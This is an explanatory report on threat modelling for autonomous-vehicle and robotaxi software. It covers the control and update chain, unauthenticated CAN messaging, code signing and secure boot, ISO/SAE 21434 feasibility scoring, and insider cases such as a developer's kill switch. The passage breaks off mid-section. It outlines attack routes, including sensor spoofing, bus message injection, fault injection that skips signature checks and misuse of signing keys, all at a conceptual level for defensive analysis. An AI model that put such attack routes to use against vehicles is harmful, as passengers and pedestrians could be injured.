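# Threat models for compromised autonomous-vehicle software

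## How autonomous vehicles are controlled, built and updated

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or aircraft that computers can operate without a person at the controls. Its autonomy software consists of the programs and learned models that turn sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration commands. Much of vehicle security is keeping attackers out of that software, but engineers also have to plan for an attacker getting in. If one does, the safety of passengers and bystanders depends on the design of the rest of the vehicle. Planning for this starts with identifying which computers can make the vehicle move and who can change the code on them.

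The car industry grades automation from level 0 to level 5. A level 2 car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. A level 4 car can drive without a human, but usually only in a mapped area and in suitable weather. Robotaxis, the driverless taxis that companies run as fleets, are level 4 vehicles.

### One braking decision

If a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead of a robotaxi moving at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), cameras record the scene, radar measures distance and speed by radio reflection, and lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. Perception programs, mostly neural networks, turn these readings into a list of objects, including the pedestrian, with their positions and speeds. Localization programs calculate the vehicle's own position by comparing lidar readings with a detailed stored map, because satellite positioning is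 too coarse. Charlie Miller, then a security engineer at the robotaxi company Cruise, described this method in a 2018 talk covered in The Register's *Say what you will about self-driving cars*.

Prediction programs then estimate where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Planning programs choose a path and a speed, in this case a stop short of the pedestrian, and control programs turn the plan into a number, such as a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. At that rate the car needs v²/2a = 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. The car covers the other 17.5 metres in just under 1.2 seconds before it must brake, so all the computing and message-passing must finish within that time.

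Software called middleware carries messages between these programs. It routes sensor data to the programs that need it, sets the order in which they run and controls what each may read or override. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual "sense, plan, act" diagram omits middleware, and so omits an important part of what an attacker can reach. Some tasks have hard deadlines, which the survey defines as those that are catastrophic to miss. An attacker who can only delay the braking task may therefore do as much harm as one who can falsify its output.

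The main computer sends the braking command over Ethernet, a fast general-purpose network, to a command gateway. This small computer passes commands on to the vehicle's older internal network, the controller area network or CAN bus. The CAN bus connects the electronic control units (ECUs), computers that each run one function, such as the windows or the engine. The brake ECU receives the command and applies the brakes.

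The basic CAN design gives the brake ECU no way to identify who sent the request. Suo, Chen and Goggin (2019) explain in *State-of-the-art Security Attacks on Sensor-Rich Automated Vehicles* that CAN messages go to every unit on the bus without authentication. An attacker who can write to a bus can therefore make its ECUs do anything they accept commands to do. Carmakers can limit the damage by putting different functions on different buses. The gateway can also limit it, because it is the last point where another computer can block a braking or steering command before an ECU acts on it.

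The operator's fleet servers, remote assistance staff and passengers can also change what the planning programs do next, though none of them controls the brakes directly. The servers send destinations, map changes and limits on where and in what weather the vehicle may drive. The assistance staff, who see a stuck vehicle's camera feeds from an office, can answer a question about the scene or propose a way round an obstacle. The operator can also order the car to pull over and shut down. A passenger can use a tablet in the car to request a stop or a new destination.

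### One line of code

A second, slower and less visible chain of control runs through the development of the vehicle's software. Suppose an engineer edits the line that sets how early the planning software begins to brake for a pedestrian. Anyone who controls the engineer's machine can alter the change before the engineer submits it to a shared repository. A colleague then reviews the source code. Finally, a build server combines it with the rest of the company's code and outside libraries, and compiles everything into the program that the vehicle runs, which the colleague has not reviewed.

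Learned models are developed in a parallel process. Engineers collect driving data, people or programs label it, and computers use the labelled data to train a model, which is stored as a file of numerical weights. Reviewers cannot check these weights line by line, as a colleague checks the braking change, so the company has to rely on testing how the model behaves in simulation and on the road.

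After testing, release staff approve the software and a signing service attaches a cryptographic signature. In code signing, the company computes a short digest of the software and signs it with a private key that it keeps secret. The vehicle recomputes the digest and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. If anyone alters the file after signing, the check fails. A valid signature identifies the key used to sign the software but doesn't show that the software is harmless, because the service also signs any malicious code that passed through review and build.

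Fleet staff then choose which vehicles get the release and when, and the update servers send it wirelessly as an over-the-air update. The vehicle checks the signature, installs the software and restarts. At each start it can repeat the check, beginning with the lowest layer of software, a procedure known as secure boot. The white paper that Miller and his Cruise colleague Chris Valasek published with the 2018 talk describes a chain of checks that begins with a key in a write-protected part of the computer (quoted in Threatpost's *Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller*, 2018). In this chain, the firmware verifies the bootloader, the bootloader verifies the operating system's kernel, and the kernel verifies the software image.

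The braking ECU has its own supply chain. Suo and colleagues describe how firmware passes from the subcomponent maker to the ECU maker, then to the carmaker, and finally to dealers or owners. Robotaxi companies have mostly added sensors and computers to an existing production car, so they inherit this older code. According to The Register, Miller and Valasek warned that a simple vulnerability in the base vehicle could let an attacker take over the self-driving equipment added to it.

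Updates sent through this path can reach a whole fleet within a day, and an attacker who controlled it would have the same reach. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. Waymo responded by tightening its weather limits and changing the vehicles' maps, and every affected vehicle had this interim update by the same date (NHTSA, 2026). The update changed where the fleet would drive, but the permanent remedy was still to come.

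### Threat model, trust boundary and trusted base

In a threat model, engineers state what they want to protect, who might attack it, what the attacker can do, and which parts of the system they assume are trustworthy. *Safety and Security in Automated Driving*, from the Shostack + Friends Blog, reduces threat modeling to questions about what engineers are working on, what can go wrong, and what to do about it.

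A threat model for the passenger tablet is a small example. The goal is that nobody can use the tablet to steer or brake the car directly. The attacker is a passenger who has twenty minutes alone with the tablet and manages to run any program they choose on it. The engineers assume that the main computer, the command gateway and the brake ECU all work correctly.

The cable between the passenger tablet and the main computer is a trust boundary, where data or commands pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. Only two kinds of message need to cross it, a request to stop and a new destination, and the main computer should discard everything else. It should also check that even a well-formed request is safe to carry out, because a compromised tablet could request a stop in the middle of a junction. Miller and Valasek state a stricter general rule, that less trusted devices should not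 be able to communicate with more trusted ones at all (eWeek, 2018). A taxi has to relax that rule a little to let passengers ask it to stop, so the list of permitted messages should be kept short.

The main computer, the gateway and the brake ECU form the trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for the claim to hold. "Trusted" here means that the claim depends on the component, whether or not anyone has good reason to be confident in it.

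If the attacker controls the main computer, the earlier claim about safe braking no longer holds, even if the wiring is unchanged and the tablet is uncompromised, because the claim depended on that computer. Any new claim has to rely on the gateway, the brake ECU and perhaps a safety monitor, a separate component that checks the autonomy software's commands and can override them. The important boundary is now the link between the main computer and the gateway. If engineers never designed a boundary there, the gateway may forward whatever it receives.

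### Faults and attacks

The flooded road was a safety fault, because the software behaved dangerously without anyone intending it to. Waymo reported another in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which its vehicles stopped for a school bus but sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Faults come from worn parts, coding errors and situations that the developers did not foresee, whereas in an attack an adversary chooses what goes wrong, when and where.

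That difference invalidates a calculation that safety engineers often rely on. Suppose autonomy software issues a dangerous command once in 100,000 hours of driving, and a safety monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 100 million hours. But an attacker who controls the autonomy software can issue dangerous commands at any time, so the first rate no longer applies. The monitor's miss rate does not apply either, because it is an average over accidental commands, and the attacker can search beforehand for commands that the monitor misses.

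The two categories overlap in practice. *Security of Emergent Automotive Systems* (2020) observes that an innocent misconfiguration in one component can leave a subtle vulnerability, so a fault that has never hurt anyone may give an attacker a way in. The professions that deal with the two categories have been slower to work together. Discussing *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper from a dozen carmakers and suppliers, Shostack + Friends Blog describes disciplines with strong safety cultures that generally leave cybersecurity out, and security specialists arguing to be included.

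### Why driverless fleets change the problem

In 2015, Miller and Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. They then spent three years defending vehicles against attacks, first at Uber, then at the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, and finally at Cruise, a majority-owned subsidiary of General Motors. Miller (2018) discussed the prospect of cars without steering wheels or brake pedals in *Applied Self-Driving Car Security*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

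Miller saw the absence of a driver as the main change. When he and Valasek turned a Jeep's steering wheel remotely, the person in the seat could at least fight the wheel. In a driverless car, he said in Dark Reading's *Miller & Valasek*, "you're completely reliant on the car to drive itself". Often nobody is aboard to notice a problem. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive.

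Attackers have more reason to target a fleet when all its vehicles run the same software. Hacking a single car is a laborious way to hurt one person, as Miller himself has said. Suo and colleagues argue that vehicles running the same programs share the same vulnerabilities, so a car that is not worth attacking alone becomes part of an infrastructure-scale target that may interest criminals and states. The white paper *Securing Self-Driving Cars (one company at a time)* also gives priority to attacks that can affect many vehicles at once. According to Asnes's slide summary of the same name, the paper's threat model sorts attacks by distance and puts long-distance attacks first for this reason, ahead of short-range wireless attacks and physical tampering, which reach fewer vehicles.

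Passengers are also a risk, because a robotaxi leaves strangers alone in the car on every trip, which a private owner rarely does. Techdirt's *Self Driving Taxis Are Going To Be A Nightmare To Secure* quotes a 2017 interview in which Miller worried about a rider who plugs a device into the diagnostic port, which gives access to the car's internal network, and then gets out. This looks like the easiest of the three problems to reduce. By 2018, he and Valasek were advising manufacturers to leave out Bluetooth and remove physical ports that a taxi does not need.

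They also thought that fleets had advantages, because the cars return to a depot where staff can inspect them, and the operator watches them constantly and can stop one remotely at the first sign of trouble. These measures help against an outsider who has not yet got in, but less against an attacker who already controls the autonomy software. The operator may be watching reports produced by that software, and an order to pull over works only if some uncompromised part of the vehicle carries it out. They did name the fleet management and update services as possible targets, but the three distances in their threat model describe outsiders, and secure boot does not protect against an employee who can get bad code signed.

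Cruise can no longer serve as a test of Miller and Valasek's design, because it recalled its vehicles and ceased operating after a series of accidents, according to Curran and colleagues. Other companies now operate the kind of fleets that Miller and Valasek anticipated. DIGITIMES's *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元* (2026) put the combined American and Chinese total at about 12,000 robotaxis in October 2026, with nearly 6,000 in 14 US cities and more than 6,700 in six Chinese ones. Waymo's public service alone reached 14 cities in September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), and Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to state figures reported by Hubbard.

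Waymo issued two recalls on one day in late November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover the company's entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. This happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, without causing a collision or injury. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Both faults affected two generations of Waymo's driving system, which is fair evidence that a flaw in shared software is not confined to one model of car.

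The number of vehicles exposed to any one flaw is set to grow. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, also gives a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, but the recall figure makes that look doubtful. Stumpf notes that a larger fleet also needs more teleoperators, the staff who assist vehicles remotely. Hiring them increases the number of people with a legitimate connection to cars on the road.

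## Specifying what the attacker can do

The threat model for the passenger tablet assumed the attacker could do only one thing, run any program on the tablet, and that assumption determined the checks on the main computer. A threat model for the whole vehicle has to specify what the attacker can do with each part they might reach. These abilities range from only influencing what the sensors pick up to signing software that every car in the fleet will install.

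### From false inputs to signing keys

An attacker who can only feed inputs has no access to the vehicle's computers. Hoque and Hasan, in *Autonomous Driving Security*, count pedestrians, people in neighbouring cars and owners of roadside equipment among such attackers. Someone at the kerb can fire laser pulses that the lidar registers as an obstacle just ahead, and a moving car may then brake hard unnecessarily. The autonomy software still decides how the car responds, so the attacker can cause only behaviour that the software would produce for some scene.

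An attacker who can send internal messages doesn't need to fool the perception programs. From the CAN bus, the attacker can address the brake ECU directly. *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems* (Pickford, Attale and colleagues) cites an analysis in which such an attacker could also impersonate other units and silence them. Carmakers can make impersonation harder by having each sender attach a code computed with a secret key. An attacker without the key can't forge that code, but can still flood the bus to block genuine messages.

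An attacker who controls a component can also use its cryptographic keys. Many ECUs keep their keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a small isolated processor on the same chip that performs cryptographic operations on request. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) states that an HSM can stop an attacker from copying a key even when the chip's main processor is compromised. But the HSM will still authenticate a false message if the compromised processor is allowed to request it. An attacker who controls the radar's processor can therefore report an empty road when a pedestrian is ahead, in messages that pass every authentication check, although the cameras and lidar will still report the pedestrian.

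An attacker who controls the main computer can write the object list, the plan and the braking command, and can make them agree with one another and with the reports sent to the operator. The attacker still controls only one car, and if the attack altered the stored software, secure boot should reject it at the next restart.

An attacker with a carmaker's private signing keys can sign malicious software that the company's vehicles will accept and that secure boot will approve each time a car starts. Medam and Bruce warn that such an attacker could put malicious firmware on vehicles at large scale. The attacker would also need access to the update servers or some other way to get the software into cars. Controlling a car doesn't give an attacker the keys, because the private key never leaves the company. A threat model therefore has to specify separately whether the attacker has the signing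 keys, a way to deliver software, and control of a car.

### Eight classes of attacker

Medam and Bruce sort attackers by where they start and estimate how capable each class is and how far the damage could spread. The ratings in the table are their judgements, not counts of incidents.

| Class | Starting position | Rating by Medam and Bruce |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Wireless or internet connection only | Moderate to high, with fleet-wide impact |
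| Local logical | Diagnostic port and service interfaces of one vehicle | Moderate |
| Physical | An ECU in hand, open to probing | High, but hard to scale |
| Supply chain | Manufacturing, integration or logistics, before delivery | Very high, across product lines |
| Insider | Authorised access at the carmaker, a supplier or a service firm | High where company processes are weak |
| Compromised backend | Update servers and cloud systems | Very high, across vehicles |
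| Adjacent ECU | One compromised computer inside the vehicle | Moderate to high, depending on how the network is divided |
| End of life | Salvaged ECUs, with years to study them | Moderate to high, but slow |

The classes overlap. An attacker in any of the other seven becomes an adjacent-ECU attacker after taking over a first computer, and an insider at the carmaker may also control the update servers. The list is most useful for deciding which entry points to guard. It helps less in deciding what the rest of the car must withstand after a break-in, because an employee and a remote intruder who both control the main computer can send the same braking commands.

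### Arbitrary access

Arbitrary access is the assumption that the attacker can make a component send any output it is physically able to send. Suppose the component is the main computer. Let U be the set of everything it can put on its wires at one moment, including nothing at all, and let u = (u₀, u₁, u₂, …) be a sequence of such outputs. Let w stand for what the attacker does not control, such as the pedestrian's movements and the grip of the road, within a range W that the engineers state. If x(t) is the state of the vehicle at time t and S is the set of safe states, a safety claim holds under arbitrary access when, from an agreed starting state,

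x(t) ∈ S for every time t, every sequence u with outputs in U, and every w in W.

A reliability claim asks for less. It attaches probabilities to the sequences and requires only that dangerous ones be rare.

The earlier example of a pedestrian 40 metres ahead of a car moving at 15 metres per second shows the difference. Suppose a safety monitor can brake the car at 5 metres per second squared. If its designers assume that a faulty main computer will hold the speed steady, the monitor can wait 1.17 seconds before braking. But if the main computer accelerates the car at 3 metres per second squared, the monitor must brake within 0.68 seconds, because the car covers the ground faster and needs more room to stop. A monitor that waited 1.17 seconds would let the car hit the pedestrian at nearly 12 metres per second.

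The claim has to cover whole sequences because individually harmless commands can add up. A gateway might accept any steering message that turns the wheels by half a degree or less, but forty such messages in a row could turn them by 20 degrees. The claim also covers an attacker who watches the network traffic and adapts to it, because whatever that attacker sends is one of these sequences.

Designers can change what the main computer is "physically able" to do. It can't send messages on a bus it isn't connected to, or authenticate messages with a key it can't use. Engineers can also limit the effect of its outputs. If the gateway blocks acceleration whenever an independent sensor detects something close ahead, the monitor in the example again has 1.17 seconds.

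The main argument for assuming arbitrary access is that it doesn't require predicting how the attacker gets in. A dishonest engineer, a tampered library and an undiscovered flaw all lead to the same analysis. The result still holds when attack tools improve, and it also covers ordinary software bugs, because a buggy program's outputs are among the sequences too. Medam and Bruce make a similar argument for ECUs in general. They note that a vehicle's lifetime may exceed 15 years, consider software vulnerabilities inevitable over that period, and treat remote code execution on at least one ECU as realistic. They conclude that secure boot and key storage must withstand a compromise of the main processor.

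This assumption is expensive, though, because a monitor that doesn't rely on the main computer needs its own processor, and probably its own sensors and power supply. Medam and Bruce themselves want defences to stay affordable for mass-produced ECUs and see diminishing returns in defending against highly specialised laboratory attackers. Some guarantees are also impossible at any cost. For example, no monitor can ensure that passengers reach their destination if the only computer able to plan a route may stop responding.

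Engineers must still trust some part of the system. If they assumed that the attacker had arbitrary access to every component, the attacker could keep the brake ECU from braking, and no claim about stopping would hold. Which parts they need to trust depends on the claim. In the designs that Medam and Bruce describe, the trusted base consists of the read-only startup code, the HSM's firmware, the hardware that controls access to both, and the circuits that speed up cryptography. Those parts can keep a key secret even when the main computer is compromised, but they don't prevent that computer from driving the car into a wall.

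Even a small trusted base can fail. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage or uses an electromagnetic pulse to make the chip skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects unsigned software. Equipment for the voltage method starts at tens of dollars. Researchers have made it work on processors certified to the highest automotive safety level, whose duplicated cores are meant to catch accidental faults. Breier and Hou also examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a debugging, programming, startup, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic computation.

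Arbitrary access is still a reasonable assumption, but for these reasons it is better applied selectively. The main computer is a natural candidate because it runs too much code for anyone to vouch for all of it. The gateway and the brake ECU do far less, so engineers have a better chance of producing evidence that these parts can be trusted.

### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

Carmakers usually start instead by estimating how hard each attack would be. They do this in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The governing standard is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021).

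In many countries, UN Regulation 155 requires a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle for type approval, the official permission that a new model needs before sale. The regulation came into force in January 2021. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that UN guidance treats compliance with the standard as a good way to meet at least part of the regulation. The United States, where most of the robotaxis outside China operate, has no type approval for cars and does not apply the regulation.

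*Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard's seven steps. For a robotaxi's automatic braking, an assessment team would begin by identifying assets, the things worth protecting, such as the braking command, which must arrive unaltered and on time. The team would also write down damage scenarios, such as the car failing to brake and hitting a pedestrian.

Next come threat scenarios, the possible causes of that damage. Many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft devised, so that they don't overlook a whole kind of threat. Its six letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, and each names the violation of one security property. The team can go through them for the link between the main computer and the command gateway:

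- Spoofing violates authenticity. Another device on the network poses as the main computer.
- Tampering violates integrity. Someone changes a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared to 0.5.
- Repudiation means denying an action afterwards. The logs cannot show which program sent the command.
- Information disclosure violates confidentiality. An eavesdropper learns where passengers are going.
- Denial of service violates availability. The braking command arrives two seconds late.
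- Elevation of privilege violates authorisation. The passenger tablet gains the ability to send braking commands.

STRIDE does not rate the severity of these threats. Breier and Hou stress that severity has to come from the damage scenario, and in an autonomous vehicle a late command may be as deadly as a false one. The categories also don't depend on who the attacker is. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) puts a factory insider who plants a backdoor and a stranger who injects code through an over-the-air update in the same category, elevation of privilege.

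In the third step, the team rates the impact of each damage scenario on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Hitting the pedestrian has a severe safety impact because that rating covers fatal injuries and life-threatening ones that the victim may not survive. The team then looks for attack paths, the sequences of actions that would bring about the threat scenario. One path might run from the cellular modem to the main computer, and another might start with an engineer's code change.

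The team rates the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high. Where several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example uses the highest rating. The team then combines feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. For a severe impact, the standard's sample matrix gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 as feasibility rises. Finally, the team decides whether to remove the feature, add a protection such as a limit in the gateway, share the risk through a contract or insurance, or accept the risk and record why.

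The standard fits robotaxi fleets poorly in two ways. First, it is written for a single item, such as one vehicle's braking system. Back-end servers are outside its scope, so teams may consider the update and signing services but don't have to. Second, its impact scale stops at "severe". An attack that could make one car kill a pedestrian gets the same safety rating as an attack that could make every car in the fleet do so, unless the company adds its own category.

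### Scoring how feasible an attack is

The standard doesn't prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but its Annex G offers three examples. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. Breier and Hou reproduce the same values, as do Unger and colleagues. The table lists these values with scores for three attackers who all want to falsify the braking command.

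| Factor | Values in Annex G | Outside attacker | Quicker outside attacker | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
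| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum and feasibility | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | 35, very low | 19, medium | 11, high |
| Risk value if impact is severe | From 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The outside attacker is an expert who needs up to six months, confidential information, fairly easy access and specialised equipment. These ratings total 35, well into the very low band for attack feasibility. If someone who is only proficient can carry out the attack in a month, the total drops to 19 and the risk value rises from 2 to 4. A published method would be enough to cause this drop without any change to the car, as would an AI model that is good at finding vulnerabilities.

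The insider is an engineer who already works on the braking software. Setting the knowledge and access factors to zero lowers the outside attacker's total from 35 to 27, which still means very low feasibility. Time makes a larger difference, because the insider doesn't need months to find a way in. If the insider needs only a week, the total falls to 11 and feasibility is high.

That result depends on scoring the knowledge factor as zero. The factor's levels describe how closely the company guards the information, so an analyst could argue that confidential information should get the same score even when the attacker already has it. The insider's total would then be 18, or medium. Zero seems better, because the total is supposed to reflect the effort an attack takes, and the insider makes no effort to obtain the information.

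Under a rule that Breier and Hou devised for hardware attacks, one path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and scores no higher on any of the five factors. The insider's path dominates the outside attacker's by this rule. The threat scenario takes the highest feasibility among its paths, so making the outside attack harder leaves the risk value at 5 until the company has dealt with the insider.

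These sums are less precise than they look, because they depend heavily on the analyst's choice of table and attacker. Pickford and colleagues use a version of the time scale that gives an elapsed time of up to six months 4 points instead of 17, and *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) does the same. On that scale the first attacker scores 22, and feasibility is low instead of very low.

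Experts also disagree about the other factors. Pickford and colleagues score an electromagnetic attack on an ECU's startup checks at 31, or very low feasibility. Breier and Hou score the same type of attack at 11, or high feasibility, for someone who follows a published method and practises on a spare unit. The 20-point gap comes from different ratings for knowledge, access and equipment. Breier and Hou assume public information and unlimited time with the unit, whereas Pickford and colleagues assume confidential information and difficult access.

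The two simpler methods in Annex G avoid such disputes by ignoring most of the detail. One rates an attack only by whether it comes over a network or needs physical access, and the other uses part of a general scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Breier and Hou show that both give every attack that needs physical access a very low feasibility rating. An attack by a depot technician who connects a laptop to the car every night would get that rating, however easy it was.

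Breier and Hou's remedy is to assume that a component can't resist hardware attacks until there is evidence that it can. Assuming arbitrary access goes further. In a TARA, it means always rating the feasibility of a false command from the main computer as high. A severe impact then always gives a risk value of 5, and better security on the modem or the build server can't reduce it. The only way to lower the risk value is to lower the impact, by making sure that a false command no longer leads to a collision.

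### Interfaces that the diagrams leave out

A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) can only rate the attack paths that analysts list, and they usually work from architecture diagrams. In *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving*, published on PlusAI's website in July 2026, Zhendong Ma argues that relying on these diagrams misses the most dangerous paths in self-driving systems. Ma is a cybersecurity engineer at PlusAI, which develops self-driving technology.

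Ma describes hypothetical middleware that accepts unauthenticated network connections from any program on the main computer. An attacker who reached it could inject messages into perception, planning and control. The diagrams wouldn't show this weakness because they represent which components exchange data, not how the code accepts it. A TARA might well include the entry "attacker injects malformed sensor data into the localization module", but it would still miss that the code never checks the length of incoming data and that other programs can access the memory holding it. In Ma's view, a review that finds every documented component covered has tested only the documentation.

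Ma adds that attackers can exploit safety mechanisms. If a watchdog stops the car when it detects an anomaly, an attacker can reliably stop the car by causing one. He recommends that security engineers read the code and attack the system before they finalise the threat model, and only then fit their findings into the standard's format.

This is one company's view. Ma's central example is hypothetical, and he gives no figures for his claim that most security teams never see the code. But Grimm and colleagues had already reported a related problem, listing finding the right level of detail for a TARA as the first of five challenges. They drew on their own industry projects and on discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies.

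The best reply to Ma is that a TARA need not stop at the top-level diagram, because the standard describes its methods as modules that teams can apply at any point in a component's life. Grimm and colleagues propose repeating the TARA as the design develops, starting with broad goals for the vehicle and then using separate diagrams and more specific threats for each component and its parts. Röttgermann and colleagues point out that the vulnerability analysis of individual components already uses the same chapter of methods. Researchers have also tried to automate the detailed work. For example, the DefenseWeaver tool in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) scores individual attack methods on the same five factors.

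The reply is right about what the standard allows, but most of Ma's complaint about practice still holds. Grimm and colleagues note that the standard doesn't specify which levels a team must analyse, so a company can comply without examining the code. A carmaker also can't assess a supplier's component properly without knowing how it works inside, yet the two typically share as little information as they can, and Grimm and colleagues knew of no common format for exchanging TARA results.

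Even a thorough analysis goes out of date. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) describes a hypothetical vehicle with sound encryption, secure boot and well-separated networks. Three years after launch, the operations team adds a remote diagnostic interface that is less carefully designed than the original system, and attackers use it to influence how the vehicle moves. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, but Grimm and colleagues found that the standard barely explains how to do so.

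Assuming arbitrary access removes part of this problem, because an attacker who may already control everything on the main computer gains nothing from an unlisted connection between two programs on it. But an unlisted connection from the main computer to the brake ECU would let commands bypass the gateway, which would invalidate any claim that relies on the gateway. Engineers who make this assumption can leave some of the main computer's internals unmapped, but they need a complete and current list of every wire, radio link and shared memory area that leads out of it.

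## Insiders with legitimate access

An insider is a person or program with legitimate access to the vehicle's code, build systems, keys or fleet controls. In the braking example, the insider's attack was rated highly feasible and the outsider's very hard. A robotaxi company has many people with such access, and the harm each could do depends on their job.

### Six jobs and their permissions

A developer can propose code changes, such as a new setting for how early the car brakes for a pedestrian. A malicious change would probably look routine but do something extra, perhaps only under a condition that the tests never create. Davis Lu, a developer at an Ohio company, wrote code of this kind for an office network. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, his "kill switch" would lock out every user if his name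 disappeared from the company's directory. The company dismissed him in September 2019, and the code disrupted the work of thousands of users worldwide. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

Testing the kill switch while Davis Lu still had his job would have shown nothing wrong. A colleague who read its code might have caught it, because its name abbreviated "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Code review is therefore a better check on a dishonest developer than testing is.

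Build engineers run the servers that compile reviewed code, so they can change a compiler setting or swap an outside library after the review. To catch this, someone has to compile the same source on a separate machine and compare the two programs.

A signing-key holder approves finished releases, and a dishonest holder could sign a build that failed its tests or came from outside the company. The company can detect this by matching every entry in the signing service's log to an approved release, but only if the holder can't use the key outside that service. It can also limit what each key can be used for. Medam and Bruce describe separate root keys for the chip maker and the carmaker, so that a compromised supplier can't access the carmaker's private keys. If someone misuses a key, the company has to revoke it on every car, including cars that are switched off or out of range.

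Fleet operators control releases, driving limits and pull-over orders, so they can do harm without writing code. They could stop every car in a city at once, or lift a restriction on driving in floods. The company can require a second person's approval for any command that affects more than a few cars, and the fleet servers can enforce that rule.

The nearest documented case involved ordinary cars. In February 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or their horns were blaring. The dealership that sold them the cars used a web service to disable the starters of customers who fell behind on payments. Staff at first blamed a systems failure, and the trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton,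 2010) reported that police charged a former employee with felony breach of computer security, alleging that he had used a former colleague's password.

In an interview cited by Softpedia, the dealership's manager said it had disabled the man's own account when it dismissed him. An owner of the company behind the service doubted that any horns had sounded in the middle of the night, because the system didn't accept horn commands after a certain hour. A limit like that applies to everyone who logs in.

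A dishonest remote assistant might tell a stuck car that a closed lane is open. Working autonomy software should still reject a path that runs into a pedestrian, and supervisors can compare the assistant's answers with the recorded camera images. An assistant usually deals only with cars that request help, so this job gives access to far fewer vehicles than the fleet operator's job does.

Service technicians have physical access to the cars. Yousseef, Satam and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Security*, note that the diagnostic port lets a user read and send messages on the internal network. When a dealer reprograms a car, the official tool usually looks up compatible software in the manufacturer's database, and the manufacturer may record the event. But Falco and Siegel (2020), in *A Distributed 'Black Box' Audit Trail Design Specification*, explain that someone can also use standard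 diagnostic services to rewrite individual memory locations. Many modules don't register this as a software change, so the recorded version no longer matches the running code. Carmakers can require the tool to authenticate, which blocks unauthorised tools but doesn't stop a technician who has an authorised one.

### Why the car can't tell who is giving the order

A valid signature on a malicious release could have three explanations. The key holder may be malicious. Someone may have bribed or threatened an otherwise honest key holder. Or an outsider may have stolen the holder's credentials. When the release arrives, the car computes

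Verify(public key, software, signature) = yes or no.

The signature check gives the same result regardless of who requested the signature or why, because its three inputs are the same in every case. A fleet server has the same problem with a stop order, since it checks only that the account has permission to send one.

The company has more information than the car, so it has a better chance of telling apart an outsider with a stolen password, a malicious employee, and an employee who has been bribed or threatened. The outsider may log in from an unfamiliar computer, and requiring a physical security token makes the password useless on its own. Neither checking the computer nor requiring a token helps against employees who use their own desks and tokens. Those who have been bribed or threatened may be willing to ask for help, so the company needs to make that easy and safe.

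### What the court cases established

Tesla sued Martin Tripp, a technician at its Nevada battery factory, in June 2018. Tesla's *Complaint* (2018) alleged that he wrote software to hack its manufacturing operating system, which tracks production, and sent several gigabytes of data to outsiders. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had already told all staff that an employee had committed "extensive and damaging sabotage" and had changed that system's code. Tripp said he was a whistleblower exposing waste and production delays.

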